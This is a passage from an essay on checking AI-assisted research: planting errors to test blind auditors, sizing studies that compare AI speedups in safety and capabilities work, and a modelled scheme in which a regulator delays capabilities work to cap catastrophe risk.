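Passing a benchmark and convincing a colleague are different standards. One standard that could apply to both safety and capabilities findings is that an independent expert would rely on the result when making a decision about a real model. The researchers would have to set this standard before anyone started work.

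The auditors would work blind, as Lijo proposes, and planted errors would show how much they miss in each field. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a language model created 25 such errors for each AI-written paper and rated how hard they were to find. The researchers then removed duplicates and errors that nobody could find in the time available, and tested whether an AI auditor helped people spot the rest. The study was small, with only four people in one group. For safety work, the planted errors should include situations that a test leaves out. For fuzzy questions, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects that finished after the AI's training data ends, since the auditors know how they turned out and the AI doesn't.

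Waiting a year for errors to surface would bias the comparison in favour of safety research. A false capabilities finding tends to show up when the next training run performs worse than expected, while a false safety finding may go unnoticed until a model encounters a situation the test left out. A fair comparison would require retesting randomly chosen results from both fields on newer models.

The study would also have to be large. METR's first trial used 246 tasks and measured the effect of AI to within about 17 per cent in either direction. Comparing the speedups in two fields with the same precision would take roughly four times as many tasks, or about a thousand. Even a study of that size might not distinguish the speedups of 1.82 and 1.57 in the earlier example, which are 16 per cent apart.

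### How long to hold back capabilities work

How hard safety findings are to check affects how useful it would be to delay capabilities teams' access to new models. The January forecaster suggested that companies could let safety researchers use each new model for a month before capabilities teams get it. If AI can do safety work that people can check quickly, the month would produce usable results. If most of the results need slow human judgement, it would mainly lengthen the queue for reviewers.

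*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a delay would have to be. It models a company that divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and to delay development by no more than twelve months, so that rivals can't catch up. The numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

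In this scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows without safety research, so that research has to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months with all the company's compute, so the total is at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and can last at most 30 with the delay. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed. If the assumption is right, customers lose at least 4.1 per cent of the value they would have received over five years under any plan of the kind Gan studies, and the plan with the smallest loss spends the first 7.5 months on safety research alone.

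Suppose the regulator had estimated that productivity by counting accepted findings, and only 55 per cent of them were correct, as in the earlier safety example. If only correct findings reduce the risk, the work would take at least 31 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.
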